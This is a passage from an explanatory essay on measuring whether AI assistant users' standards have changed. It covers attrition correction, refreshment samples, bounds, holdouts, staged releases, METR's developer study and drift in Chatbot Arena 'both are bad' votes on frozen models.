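The analyst estimates each user's chance of staying with a model fitted to facts recorded before anyone left, such as recent acceptance, any drop from the user's normal level, kinds of task and tenure. Deng and colleagues warn that demographic variables alone are unlikely to correct for attrition. Monthly probabilities multiply, so a user with a 90% chance of staying each month has a 53% chance of still being there after six months and gets a weight of about 1.9 (1/0.53).

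The weighted stayers should then resemble all the original users in month 1. If the original users accepted 67.5% of answers and the weighted stayers accepted 70%, the weights haven't fully corrected for the users who left. A good match is necessary but not sufficient, because the two groups could still differ in unrecorded ways. If every user of a certain kind left, no set of weights can represent them.

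Very large weights are another danger. Suppose 990 stayers have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 50. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here the result is about 85, so the weighted average of these 1,000 people is roughly as precise as an unweighted average of 85. Capping the weights at, say, 10 makes the average steadier but corrects less fully for the users who left. Reporting the result with and without the cap is sensible.

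### Refreshment samples

An analyst who can collect new data has a better way to check the weights. *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2001) studies surveys that replace dropouts with a refreshment sample, which is a group of new people drawn at random from the original population. This sample shows what the whole population looks like at the later date, so researchers can use it to test the assumption that the recorded data explain who left. In the example where people gave up early in month 7, the stayers accepted 66.7% of answers, but a refreshment sample would accept only 60%.

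Inside a company, the analyst could draw a refreshment sample from the staff list as it stood in month 1, and pay those people to try the assistant on a few set tasks whether or not they still use it. If many refused, the original problem of missing people would return. People who started using the assistant between months 1 and 7 can't serve as the sample because they are a different population, and in the invented dataset they are all lenient. A new random draw of current users wouldn't work either, because it leaves out everyone who quit.

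A refreshment sample gives the average change without any theory of why people left, but it doesn't show how many individuals changed. Deng and colleagues explain this with a survey that asks one yes-or-no question twice. In the equivalent for an assistant, each person accepts or rejects an answer in month 1 and another in month 7, and either stays or leaves, which makes eight combinations. The stayers' records give the counts for four of them. For the leavers, the analyst knows the month 1 verdicts and can work out the total number of acceptances and rejections in month 7 from the refreshment sample.

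Suppose 150 of 250 leavers accepted in month 1, and the refreshment sample implies that 165 would have accepted in month 7. That is a net rise of 15, but the number who switched from rejecting to accepting could be anywhere from 15 to 100, because others may have switched the opposite way.

Hirano and colleagues get a single answer by assuming that the chance of leaving can depend on the first verdict and on the second, but not on the combination of the two. This assumption might not hold for an AI assistant. People who go from accepting answers to rejecting them may be especially likely to leave, because they are disappointed in an assistant they used to trust.

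Deng and colleagues tested the Hirano model on 500 simulated datasets, each with 10,000 original participants. A comparison model, which assumed that the recorded data explained who left, estimated one group's second-round "yes" rate at about 63%, when the true rate was 57%. None of its 500 intervals for the underlying coefficient contained the true value. The Hirano model recovered the true value, and 98% of its intervals contained it. But Deng and colleagues generated the data according to the Hirano model's assumption, so the test shows how much a refreshment sample can help when that assumption is right.

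*Closed-form estimation and inference for panels with attrition and refreshment samples* (Franguridi and Kosenkova, 2024) offers a related assumption that makes the calculation much simpler. This assumption isn't weaker than the original, and some patterns of leaving satisfy only one of the two. Monthly records need a version for more than two periods, which *Nonignorable Attrition in Multi-period Panels with Refreshment Samples* provides.

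### Putting bounds on the missing answers

Without new data, an analyst can work out how much the users who left could change the average. *Generalized Method of Moments with Partially Missing Data* (Franguridi and Moon, 2025) develops the general method, which fills in the most extreme values that the missing people could have had. In the invented dataset, stayers make up three-quarters of the original users and accept 76% of answers in month 7 at the fixed task mix, so they contribute 57 points to the average for all original users. The leavers could add anywhere from 0 points, if they would have rejected every answer, to 25 points, if they would have accepted every one. The average is therefore between 57% and 82%, which is a change of between −10.5 and +14.5 points from 67.5%.

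Those bounds don't show whether acceptance rose. The analyst can narrow them by making an assumption about the users who left, who accepted 60% of answers in month 1.

| Assumed acceptance among leavers in month 7 | Change among all original users |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | −10.5 to +14.5 points |
| Within 10 points of their month 1 rate | +2.0 to +7.0 points |
| Between no change and the 6-point rise of strict stayers | +4.5 to +6.0 points |

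For the rise to vanish, the leavers' acceptance would have needed to fall from 60% to 42% while that of the strict users who stayed rose from 60% to 66%. That is possible if the leavers quit because the new model was bad at their work, but otherwise it seems unlikely.

These bounds describe the 800,000 original users. If the question is only about people who still rely on the assistant, the missing answers from users who left don't matter, but the fact that they left after bad months still does. The bounds also have sampling error. Franguridi and Moon warn that the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples users, can fail when the value being tested lies at the edge of the range, and give a corrected version.

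#### Narrower bounds from experiments

Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, found much tighter bounds when he studied whether Job Corps, an American training programme, raised hourly wages. A government study had offered the programme to applicants at random, but only people with jobs had wages to compare, and the programme itself affected who had a job. Worst-case bounds on its effect ran from −75% to +80%. Lee's method put the effect 90 weeks after random assignment between 4.2% and 4.3%, even though about 54% of the wages were missing.

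His method trims the group with more users remaining. Suppose a company gives a new layout to a random 1,000 of 2,000 users, and 800 of them remain later, compared with 750 of the 1,000 who kept the old layout. The new layout apparently retained 50 extra people, but the analyst can't tell which ones. She removes the 50 most accepting users from the 800 and recalculates the average, then puts them back and removes the 50 least accepting instead. Suppose the 800 accept 76% of answers on average, the top 50 accept 100%, and the bottom 50 accept 30%. The two trimmed averages are then 74.4% and 79.1%. If users with the old layout accept 74%, the new layout raised acceptance by between 0.4 and 5.1 points.

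The method assumes that the company assigned users to the groups at random, so it doesn't work for a plain comparison of month 1 with month 7. It also assumes that the new layout changes people's decisions to stay in only one direction. If 100 people stayed because of the layout and 50 left because of it, the group would still end up with 50 more people, but trimming 50 would no longer be enough.

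*Better Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) shows that this second assumption fails in the Job Corps data when applied to everyone at once. Semenova's version lets the direction differ between kinds of people, and uses facts recorded before the experiment to tighten the bounds. Lee's method also doesn't give the average effect for everyone, as *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) points out. In the layout example, the answer covers only people who would have stayed with either layout.

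Following up with the leavers can narrow the bounds with fewer assumptions. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) propose contacting a random sample of the missing people and applying worst-case bounds only to those who still can't be reached. Suppose the analyst asks a random sample of leavers in the invented dataset to judge some answers in month 7. 80% of them agree to take part, and they accept 64% of the answers. The people still unaccounted for represent 5% of the original users. The range for the overall change shrinks from 25 points wide to 5, and now runs from +2.3 to +7.3. This assumes that former users judge answers in a paid exercise much as they would have judged them at work.

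### METR's missing developers

Dissatisfied users leave the invented dataset, but the keenest users were the ones missing from an experiment by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems. In data from February to June 2025, METR had found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). In August 2025 it began a new study to see whether newer tools had changed the result, and in February 2026 it reported that the new data were unreliable.

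The second study covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first study. The developers listed tasks they planned to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

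Neither interval accounts for the people and tasks that never entered the study. More developers than before said they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who joined, 30–50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Developers were also less likely to finish the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

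METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Based on interviews and surveys, it believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason people refused. The study can't separate the two causes, though METR could do so in future by offering the old rate to a random half of the people it invites.

METR concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger. A blogger, TFD (2026), tried to estimate the difference in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled these high values, the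 overall speedup would be around 20%. But TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speedup, and the 25% is likely to be partly luck because it is the highest of 57 noisy estimates. So 20% is better read as what the speedup could be if selection was strong than as an estimate of what it was.

Other designs would change which developers and tasks are lost. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from withholding any but would make the work less like what they usually do. A third option is to have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. METR expects that developers would then withhold fewer tasks but that more of them would refuse to take part.

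A study of standards could lose people for similar reasons. If users had to check half of their answers line by line, those who had relaxed their standards the most would find this the most tiresome and might be the first to refuse. The study would then understate how far standards had fallen.

### Users who leave only in part

The developers who withheld tasks from METR were still in the study, and users can similarly withhold some tasks from an assistant. Someone who keeps using one assistant for emails but switches to a competitor's for contracts is still a stayer by any of the definitions above.

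Suppose a strict user rejected most answers about contracts and now takes that work elsewhere, but still uses the assistant for spreadsheets. Her acceptance rate for hard tasks rises, just as it does when discouraged users abandon their hardest work. A fixed-effects regression that controls only for whether a task is easy or hard treats this rise as a within-user change. Weighting to account for departed users doesn't correct this, because she hasn't left. She appears much easier to satisfy, though she may have moved the contracts because her standards for them were high.

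A user may stop bringing contracts to an assistant but keep bringing spreadsheets, and accept answers about spreadsheets as often as before. To account for this, the analyst can treat each combination of a user and a kind of task as a separate unit that can leave, give it its own baseline, and plot its acceptance rate in the months before it disappeared. If people tend to take a kind of task elsewhere after a month in which they happened to get bad answers, the analyst needs to weight the remaining combinations, just as they would weight the remaining users if whole users had left.

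This works only if the task labels separate contracts from spreadsheets and users bring each kind of task often enough. If each user's ten conversations a month are spread over several kinds of task, many combinations of user and task will be missing from month 7 by chance. If the missing combinations accounted for a fifth of month 1's conversations, worst-case bounds on the change in acceptance would be 20 points wide.

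Users can also look stricter when they move only some of their tasks elsewhere. If people start asking their phone's built-in assistant for simple facts and bring only awkward questions to the assistant under study, acceptance will fall within any task label that covers both kinds of question.

The log of one product rarely shows where the missing tasks went. A company with several products can sometimes follow an account across them, for example when a user moves coding work from a chat site to a coding agent. For tasks that go to a competitor, the analyst has to ask users or rely on indirect signs, such as users pasting in drafts that another assistant wrote.

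## Separating a new model from a changed user

After the adjustments for tasks, new users and departures, the acceptance rate among users who stayed in the invented dataset is still 6.0 points higher in month 7 than in month 1. The new model accounts for 4 of those points and lowered standards for 2, but an analyst can't determine this split from the records, because they would look the same if the model had added 8 points and stricter standards had removed 2.

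### Why following users for longer doesn't help

Sociologists face this problem when they ask whether people change because they grow older or because the times change. A person's age is always the current year minus their year of birth. For users of an assistant,

tenure = calendar month − start month

Suppose acceptance rises by *A* points with each month of tenure, by *B* points with each calendar month, and by *C* points with each month later that a user started. Then

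acceptance = constant + *A* × tenure + *B* × calendar month + *C* × start month

Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, explain why no dataset can recover all three numbers. Add any amount *v* to *A*, subtract it from *B* and add it to *C*. The predicted acceptance rate changes by

*v* × (tenure − calendar month + start month)

and the bracket is always zero. Every value of *v* therefore fits the records equally well.

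A user's start month never changes, so tenure and calendar time rise together and the analyst can estimate only *A* + *B*. For the stayers that sum is 1 point a month, or 6 points over six months. Fosse and Winship warn that following the same people over time does not solve this problem, though some researchers think it does. Comparing different people in a single week doesn't solve it either, because that gives only *A* − *C*. Anthropic's gap between long-standing and newer Claude users is an estimate of *A* − *C*.

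Even knowing *A* and *B* separately wouldn't distinguish a new model from lower user standards. A new model that reaches everyone on the same date belongs to the calendar part, but a fall in standards could belong to either. One user may lower their standards after months of practice, while another does so because colleagues and news reports have persuaded everybody that AI answers are good enough. Varying which AI model users get usually helps more than changing the statistical analysis.

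Comparing newcomers with earlier newcomers removes the effect of tenure, since neither group has any, but it isolates the model's effect only if *C* is zero. In the invented dataset, *C* isn't zero, because the entrants are more lenient than the original users. The entrants accept 79% of answers in month 7 at the fixed task mix, and the original users accepted 67.5% in month 1. If the analyst attributed the whole 11.5-point difference to the model, the 6.0-point rise among stayers would imply that their standards had risen enough to lower acceptance by 5.5 points.

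### Looking for a jump on the release date

The three effects are inseparable only in their straight-line trends. Fosse and Winship point out that the data can still reveal bends and jumps. A new model often arrives on a single day, so its effect may appear as a jump.

Suppose the company released its new model halfway through the period. The stayers' acceptance drifts up from 70% in month 1 to 71% just before the release, jumps to 75% within days, and drifts up to 76% by month 7. The new model accounts for the 4-point jump, and changes in the users account for the 2 points of drift.

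This works if the model has its full effect at once and users' standards don't shift on the same day, but neither is certain. People may need weeks to discover what a new model does well, so some of its effect would be counted as part of the drift. If a company ships a small update every two weeks, the data will show a gradual change rather than a large jump.

An analyst who can't find a jump can still narrow the range of possible estimates by assuming something about the size or sign of the new model's effect. Fosse and Winship recommend this over methods that produce a single figure from hidden assumptions. If the new model didn't make answers less acceptable, lowered standards explain at most 6.0 points. If separate tests suggest that the model raised acceptance by 3 to 5 points, lowered standards explain between 1 and 3.

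### Keeping some users on the old model

The most convincing way to separate a new model's effect from a change in users is a holdout, a randomly chosen group that keeps the old model while everyone else gets the new one. In the invented dataset, stayers in a holdout would accept 72.0% of answers in month 7 at the fixed task mix, up from 70.0% in month 1, so 2.0 points of the rise happen without the new model. The other stayers accept 76.0% in month 7, and the 4.0-point difference between the groups is the new model's effect.

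The holdout doesn't have to be large. Chance typically moves one user's rate by about 20 points between the two months, but averaging over 1,600 stayers reduces the margin of error to about 1 point either way, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to about 0.4. But a 1-point margin is wide for a 2-point effect, so the larger group is worth having.

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but the users who remain in each group may differ if people kept on the old model leave sooner. Because the company assigned the models at random, Lee's trimming method can put bounds on the resulting bias. Some people kept on the old model will also try the new one on a colleague's account or use a competitor's model.

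A better model may also change its users' standards, which is a harder problem. Suppose its better answers add 5 points to acceptance, but seeing them makes users stricter, which lowers acceptance by 1 point. The difference between the groups is still 4.0 points, which correctly measures the release's effect on acceptance. But the 2.0 points in the holdout describe only people who never had the new model. Among those who did, the net effect of changed standards is 1 point.

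A company that forgot to set up a holdout can sometimes create one late by returning a random sample of users to the old model for two weeks in month 7. But these users are used to the new model, so they may judge the old one more harshly than if they had never left it. Their acceptance rate might be 71% instead of 72%, and the analyst would then attribute 5 points of the increase to the new model and 1 to lowered standards.

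### Releasing the model in stages

A company may refuse to leave anyone on an old model for half a year but be willing to release the new one in stages. Each month, the analyst can then compare users who already have the new model with users still waiting for it.

*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) sets out two assumptions behind such comparisons. The first is that acceptance would have moved in parallel in every group without the new model. The second is that users don't change their behaviour before their own release date. The first assumption fails if the company releases the model to paying customers first and their standards are already changing differently from other users'. The second fails if people who hear that a better model is coming save their hard tasks for it or lose patience with the old one. Randomising the release dates addresses the first problem but not the second.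 *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (2018) shows that when the dates are random, the usual regression estimate is a weighted average of the effects of receiving the change earlier or later.

If every group eventually gets the new model, the original problem can come back, because

months since release = calendar month − release month

Suppose one group gets a new model in month 2 and another in month 4, and acceptance in both rises by 1 point a month throughout. Acceptance may have been rising anyway, with no effect from the model, or the release may have caused the whole rise, with users reacting before it and responding more strongly as time passes. A regression that estimates a separate effect for each month before and after a group's release fits both explanations equally well. Comparing these groups with one that never gets the model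 distinguishes the two explanations, because that group's trend shows what happens without a release.

The usual regression can also go wrong by using one number for the model's effect. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* works through a case with two groups and three months. Group 1 gets the model in month 2 and group 2 gets it in month 3, and the regression estimates

group 1's effect in month 2 + ½ × group 2's effect in month 3 − ½ × group 1's effect in month 3

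Suppose the model adds 4 points in each group's first month, and 8 points in group 1's second month because people have learned to use it. The estimate is 4 + 2 − 4 = 2 points, smaller than any of the true effects. The regression uses group 1 as a comparison for group 2 in month 3, so group 1's further improvement lowers the estimate. An analyst who subtracted those 2 points from the rise among stayers would attribute too much of the rise to lowered standards.

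In this example, only the month 2 comparison is clean, because group 2 is still using the old model then. By month 3 nobody is left on the old model, so measuring how the effect grew requires a further assumption.

### When users choose their own model

Some services offer several model versions at once. If the service randomly assigns a version to each conversation, every user's history contains a small holdout. If users choose the version themselves, comparing versions also means comparing the people who chose them and the tasks they used them for.

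Zhu and colleagues report that WildChat had two interfaces that looked the same, one for GPT-3.5 and, from October 2023, one for GPT-4. When people tried new wordings after moving to GPT-4, the cause could have been the model or whatever made them move.

Self-selection can even reverse the sign of the new model's apparent effect. Suppose the invented assistant offers both models in month 7, and 80% of the strict stayers choose the new one but only 20% of the lenient stayers do. At the fixed task mix, strict stayers accept 62% of the old model's answers and 66% of the new model's, while lenient stayers accept 77% and 81%.

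| Model chosen | Strict stayers | Lenient stayers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40,000 | 320,000 | 75.3% |
| New | 160,000 | 80,000 | 71.0% |

The new model is 4 points better for every user but looks 4.3 points worse in the table. An analyst who relied on the table would conclude that lowered standards had added more than 10 points.

Comparing the same person's judgments of the old and new models removes the difference between strict and lenient users, but it doesn't account for why people switch. Someone who keeps the old model for emails and uses the new one for contracts is judging different work with each. Someone who switches after a run of bad answers would probably have gotten better answers the next month without switching.

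### Frozen models, and names that don't freeze anything

Freezing the model rules out model improvement as a cause of rising acceptance. If stayers use the same version in months 1 and 7 and their acceptance rises by 2.0 points at the fixed task mix, the rise could still come from changes in how they prompt the model or check its output.

A model's displayed name does not reliably show whether the model stays the same. Chen and colleagues sorted the 129 model names that appeared on Chatbot Arena during their study into three groups. Thirty-three were dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613, which the vendor publishes as unchanging. Another 73 were models with published weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. The other 23 were names that could point to different models at different times, such as gemini-pro or chatgpt-4o-latest. An analyst who treated one of those 23 as fixed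 might mistake an unannounced upgrade for a fall in users' standards.

A fixed model version can still behave differently, because the company running it can rewrite its hidden instructions, change how randomly it picks words, or cap the length of its answers. Chen and colleagues looked for such changes by tracking answer length in 40 of their frozen models, holding constant the opposing model, the length of the prompt and whether it was in English. Only eight passed their strict test of stability. Answers from Claude 3 Opus became about 3% shorter each month, and answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 about 6% longer, although Llama's weights were public and fixed. The answers people saw were therefore less constant than the weights, but this doesn't prove that anyone altered the service, since people may have asked for different things.

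Analysts can check for unrecorded model changes by sending the same few hundred requests to the product every week, with the same settings, and keeping the answers. A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so analysts should look for a lasting shift in length, refusals or errors. If the answers shift in this way while the recorded version stays the same, analysts should add a new version label to the log from that week.

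### The Chatbot Arena study

Chatbot Arena kept many old models in use as it added new ones, which unintentionally created something close to a frozen-model study. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can choose one, call a tie, or vote "both are bad". A "both are bad" vote means that even the better answer fell below the visitor's threshold.

Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, covering 106 frozen models in 2,231 pairings. Their regression gives each pair its own baseline, so the arrival of better models can't change the estimate. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and the share kept rising.

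| What stays the same | Rise in "both are bad" per month | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of models | 1.71 points | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| Pair of models, 2024 only | 1.91 points | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| Voter, and pair of models | 1.90 points | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 points | 1.0 to 3.6 |
| Pair of models, first votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 points | 1.0 to 1.5 |

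The increase also appears without the regression. Fourteen model pairs received at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for all fourteen pairs, and the average rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The speed of the rise is less certain than its direction. Chen and colleagues convert the monthly figure to about 21 points a year. But when they estimate each month separately, the share for a given pair is 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, or about 14 points a year. The first estimate is probably higher because 92% of these votes came in 2024, when the share was rising faster. Among the few pairs that stayed on the site for at least six months, the share rose 1.10 points a month.

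#### Newcomers and experienced voters

Individual voters became harsher over time, but new voters also started out harsher than earlier new voters had. On a given pair, a voter's first recorded vote was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" in August 2024 than in May 2023.

In the algebra of tenure, freezing the models removes model improvements from *B*. The change within the same voter is *A* + *B*, or 1.90 points a month. First votes involve no tenure, so comparing them by date gives *B* + *C*, or 1.25 points a month. If later arrivals were otherwise the same kind of people as earlier ones, *C* would be zero, *B* 1.25 and *A* 0.65. About two-thirds of a voter's growing harshness would then have come from changes that also affected people who had never voted on the site. This estimate is rough because the 1.90 comes only from voters seen over at least a month, and later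 arrivals may have been more sceptical.

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with adaptation-level theory, a psychological theory that people judge a thing against a reference built from everything similar they have experienced. As AI in general improves, the reference rises, including for people who have used it elsewhere. Voters who had just seen a strong model were not harsher on the next pair, which is consistent with the slow change the theory suggests. Arena picks the models, so voters' own choices don't confound that test. The result also suggests that if a few old-model answers are mixed into each user's conversations, the contrast with the new model may not distort the comparison.

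#### A stable ranking

Careless voters might also click "both are bad" more often. But they would pick the better answer less reliably, so the stronger model's share of the remaining votes would fall towards half. In 2024 that share stayed flat, with a trend of 0.00 points a month and a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points over the whole 7.4 months, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points.

*ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* (2026), a report on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, wrongly attributes the harsher votes partly to users no longer telling better answers from worse. The evidence against such carelessness comes from 2024, however, because the ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and only partly recovered.

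#### Correcting one model with the others

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the drift could be removed. They took the 18 frozen models with the most usable votes, of which 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. A company watching only one of those 17 might have thought it was deteriorating. For each model, the researchers estimated the month-by-month drift from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. The average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

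The equivalent for an assistant is to answer a small random share of requests with several old models, then subtract the drift in their acceptance from the drift in the current model's. The difference is an estimate of how much the product itself has changed. The drift in the old models' acceptance is more interesting to someone studying standards.

The correction shows that a common cause affected the models, but not that the cause was the voters' standards. If everyone had started asking harder questions, or Arena had changed in a way that hurt every model equally, the same subtraction would have removed that effect too.

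### How a flat rate hid the change

The share of all Arena votes that were "both are bad" rose from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Someone who saw only those two figures would conclude that very little had changed.

The models had improved so much that one drawn from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. That alone should have made rejections fall steeply. But the share of rejections rose by 17.8 points for any given pair of models and by only 1.2 points overall, so the switch to better models must have lowered the overall share by roughly 17 points.

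This is a real example of the second reading of the invented dataset, in which the model adds 8 points and stricter users take away 2. It also goes against the worry that users have lowered their standards. If the study is right, a level acceptance rate between 2023 and 2024 is better evidence that an assistant's users became harder to please than that they stopped caring.

### How far to trust it

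There are several reasons for caution, and they don't all push in the same direction.

The log identifies voters by network address, so a succession of people sharing one address can look like a single voter growing harsher. With complete turnover, the rise would be about 1.25 points a month, the figure for first votes, even if no individual changed. The measured rise is 1.90, so turnover probably doesn't explain all of it. Regular voters whose addresses change are also counted as new, so some recorded first votes come from people who had voted before.

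Voters seen over at least a month are the ones who came back. If others quit after an unlucky session, those who stayed would seem to grow harsher even if they hadn't changed, as in the previous section's example of users leaving after a bad month. First votes avoid this problem because nobody has had a chance to leave yet, and they show a smaller but clear rise.

To test whether changes in what users asked could explain the rise, Chen and colleagues had to rely on the language of the prompt and on labels for things like code, mathematics and difficulty, because the log contains no text. Adjusting for these reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. Among easy English requests with a single exchange, it was 1.30 points. But the labels and other prompt details together explained only about 2% of the variation in votes within a pair, so they could have missed a great deal. The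 researchers calculate that unrecorded features of prompts would need to explain about twelve times as much for the trend to disappear, if those features had changed in the same way as the recorded ones. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to explain all of the rise, though they could well account for some of it.

Changes to the models' settings are a more likely explanation for the rise than the newness of the "both are bad" button. The button was two days old when the study period began, and people may have needed time to start using it, but the rise was faster in 2024 than in 2023, which isn't what a new button would produce. Restricting the analysis to pairs with stable answer length cuts the rise from 1.71 points a month to 1.16, and restricting it to short stretches between changes to the web page cuts it to 1.03. About 1 point a month may be a safer estimate.

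The frozen pairs also show a few sudden jumps that need explaining. "Both are bad" verdicts rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, but fell by 1.3 points when GPT-4 Turbo arrived the previous month. They rose by 8.7 points on 7 August 2024, when traffic to the site surged. Excluding that last week still leaves a rise of 1.56 points a month. These jumps complicate the release-date method described above. Verdicts on old models can move in the same week as a release, so a product's jump in acceptance on that date could include some of this movement.

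#### Arena isn't a workplace

My biggest doubt about applying the result to assistants concerns what people were doing on Arena.

People visit Arena to compare models. They may type a riddle or a test question, they don't have to use the answer, and they lose nothing by rejecting it. At work, rejecting an answer means writing another request or doing the job by hand. The same person could become pickier on Arena, as practice helps them notice flaws, while accepting rougher drafts at work to meet deadlines.

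Users' thresholds and checking may also change together on Arena, where the votes can't separate the two, but at work users may check less without changing their thresholds.

### After August 2024

The study ends before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became common. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk based on Arena's own data, gives later figures for votes comparing the 25 strongest models. "Both are bad" made up about 17–20% of these votes before reasoning models, about 12% after OpenAI's o1, and about 9% in the most recent period. On expert software requests, the share fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

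So the balance of the earlier period ended, and models improved faster than any rise in standards. The top 25 are a different set of models each time, and Gostev notes that users' requests and expectations have also changed, so the falling rate among new models is consistent with standards either continuing to rise or levelling off. If the earlier drift of 1.71 points a month had continued for another 18 months, a pair of models that had both answers rejected 20% of the time in August 2024 would now have both rejected about half the time. If standards had levelled off instead, the rate for that pair would still be about 20%.

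Arena's published scores can't show whether the model or the user changed. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that the site fixes one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at a score of 1114 and measures the others relative to it. If people became equally dissatisfied with every model, no score would change.

The same post announced a more useful dataset of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, with their full text and votes, including "both are bad". Researchers could use it to compare verdicts on closely matched requests, which the earlier log didn't allow. However, an interface introduced on 27 May lets people continue after voting and shows the winning answer to the next two models, so people judge something different in later votes than in their first. The comparison should therefore use only first votes, which make up about 70% of the total. Researchers would also need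 to check the labels, because LMArena attributes much of an apparent fall in instruction-following requests to a change in the model that assigns the labels.

A drift of 1 or 2 points a month is hard to detect in three months, especially when the interface changed partway through. A stronger test would have today's voters compare answers from the mid-2024 models, with the models' names hidden and their original settings restored, and count how often voters still find at least one of the two answers good enough.

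## Testing the standard itself with fixed answers and second measures

Acceptance among stayers in the invented dataset still rises by 2.0 points when the tasks, users and model are held fixed. An analyst who has only the records can't yet conclude that standards fell, because the stayers may have learned to write better requests, begun checking less and missing flaws, or changed how they rate. To rule out better requests, the analyst can have users judge answers saved earlier instead of answers to their own new requests.

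### Judging stored answers

In month 1 the analyst saves several hundred requests, half easy and half hard, along with the old model's answers, which become the reference answers. Each participating user reads 20 reference answers, drawn at random, and says whether they would accept each one if they had made the request. In month 7 the same users judge another 20 from the same pool.

Suppose the stayers accept 70% of the reference answers in month 1. If they accept 72% in month 7, their judgement has changed by as much as the gain in the logs. If they still accept 70%, that gain probably came from better prompts. Everyone must judge every answer, so the result doesn't depend on who chooses to rate. The test is also stricter than comparing frozen model pairs on Chatbot Arena, where voters still wrote their own prompts.

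Users shown the same 20 answers twice may remember their verdicts and repeat them to be consistent, which would hide a change in their standards. Drawing a new set of answers from the same pool the second time avoids this, as long as each answer appears equally often in both months. The margin of error is about ±0.9 points with 1,000 users and about ±0.4 with 5,000. The pool should exclude answers that go out of date, such as those about prices or news, because an answer that was correct in month 1 might deserve rejection in month 7.

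Repeatedly rating things can change how people rate them. Medical Xpress (2018) describes experiments by O'Connor and Cheema in which students rated ten short stories in random order, one a day, over two weeks. Their ratings rose over time, although the later stories were no better on average. O'Connor and Cheema found a similar pattern in 991 course sections at an American university, where the same instructors gave higher grades in successive sections. Neither better students nor general grade inflation explained the rise.

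An analyst can measure this effect by holding back a random half of the users until month 7 and comparing their first verdicts with the other half's first verdicts in month 1, counting only users who stay. If the held-back users accept 72% of answers and the practised users accept 73%, the exercise has added one percentage point. Ordinary use is also practice, but if months of judging answers at work make people more lenient, the analyst should keep that effect in the estimate because it is one way standards fall.

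#### Other people's requests and no deadline

Most reference answers respond to somebody else's request, and a judge can't know everything that person wanted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that about half of users' objections concern things that wouldn't matter to everyone who asked the same question. A test that uses other people's requests therefore measures standards for general faults, such as a wrong figure, better than standards for personal ones, such as a tone the user dislikes. Giving judges requests from their own occupation helps a little.

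In a test, as in Chatbot Arena, rejecting an answer also takes less effort than it does at work. If deadlines led people to accept worse answers, they may return to their old standard in a test without deadlines and accept 70% of the answers both times. The analyst can restore some of that effort by asking participants to repair each answer they reject. With users' consent, the company could also show a stored answer in ordinary use when a new request closely matches an old one, though only for tasks where a mediocre answer does no harm.

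The users who have relaxed their standards most may be the most likely to refuse the test. The logs still cover people who refuse, so researchers can compare their acceptance in ordinary use with that of the participants. Suppose a quarter of the users who stayed take the test, and their acceptance in ordinary use rose by 0.5 points, against 2.5 points among the rest. An unchanged test result would then be weak evidence about the users who stayed as a whole.

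### Planted errors

If acceptance of the reference answers does rise to 72%, users may have lowered their thresholds or may only be reading less closely. Planted errors can separate the two. The analyst takes answers that nearly everyone accepted and puts one known mistake into each, such as a wrong total or a missing condition. Let *n* be the chance that a user notices the mistake, and *t* the chance that they accept the answer after noticing it. If users accept whenever they notice nothing wrong, then

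acceptance of flawed answers = (1 − *n*) + *n* × *t*

Either term could raise this figure, so the analyst marks the mistake in a random selection of the flawed answers. Because users who see the marked answers know about the flaw, the share they accept gives *t* directly.

| | Month 1 | Month 7 if users check less | Month 7 if thresholds fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who notice the mistake | 80% | 67% | 80% |
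| Acceptance, mistake unmarked | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Acceptance, mistake marked | 25% | 25% | 37.5% |

The unmarked answers give the same result in both versions of month 7. Acceptance of the marked answers rises only if thresholds fall.

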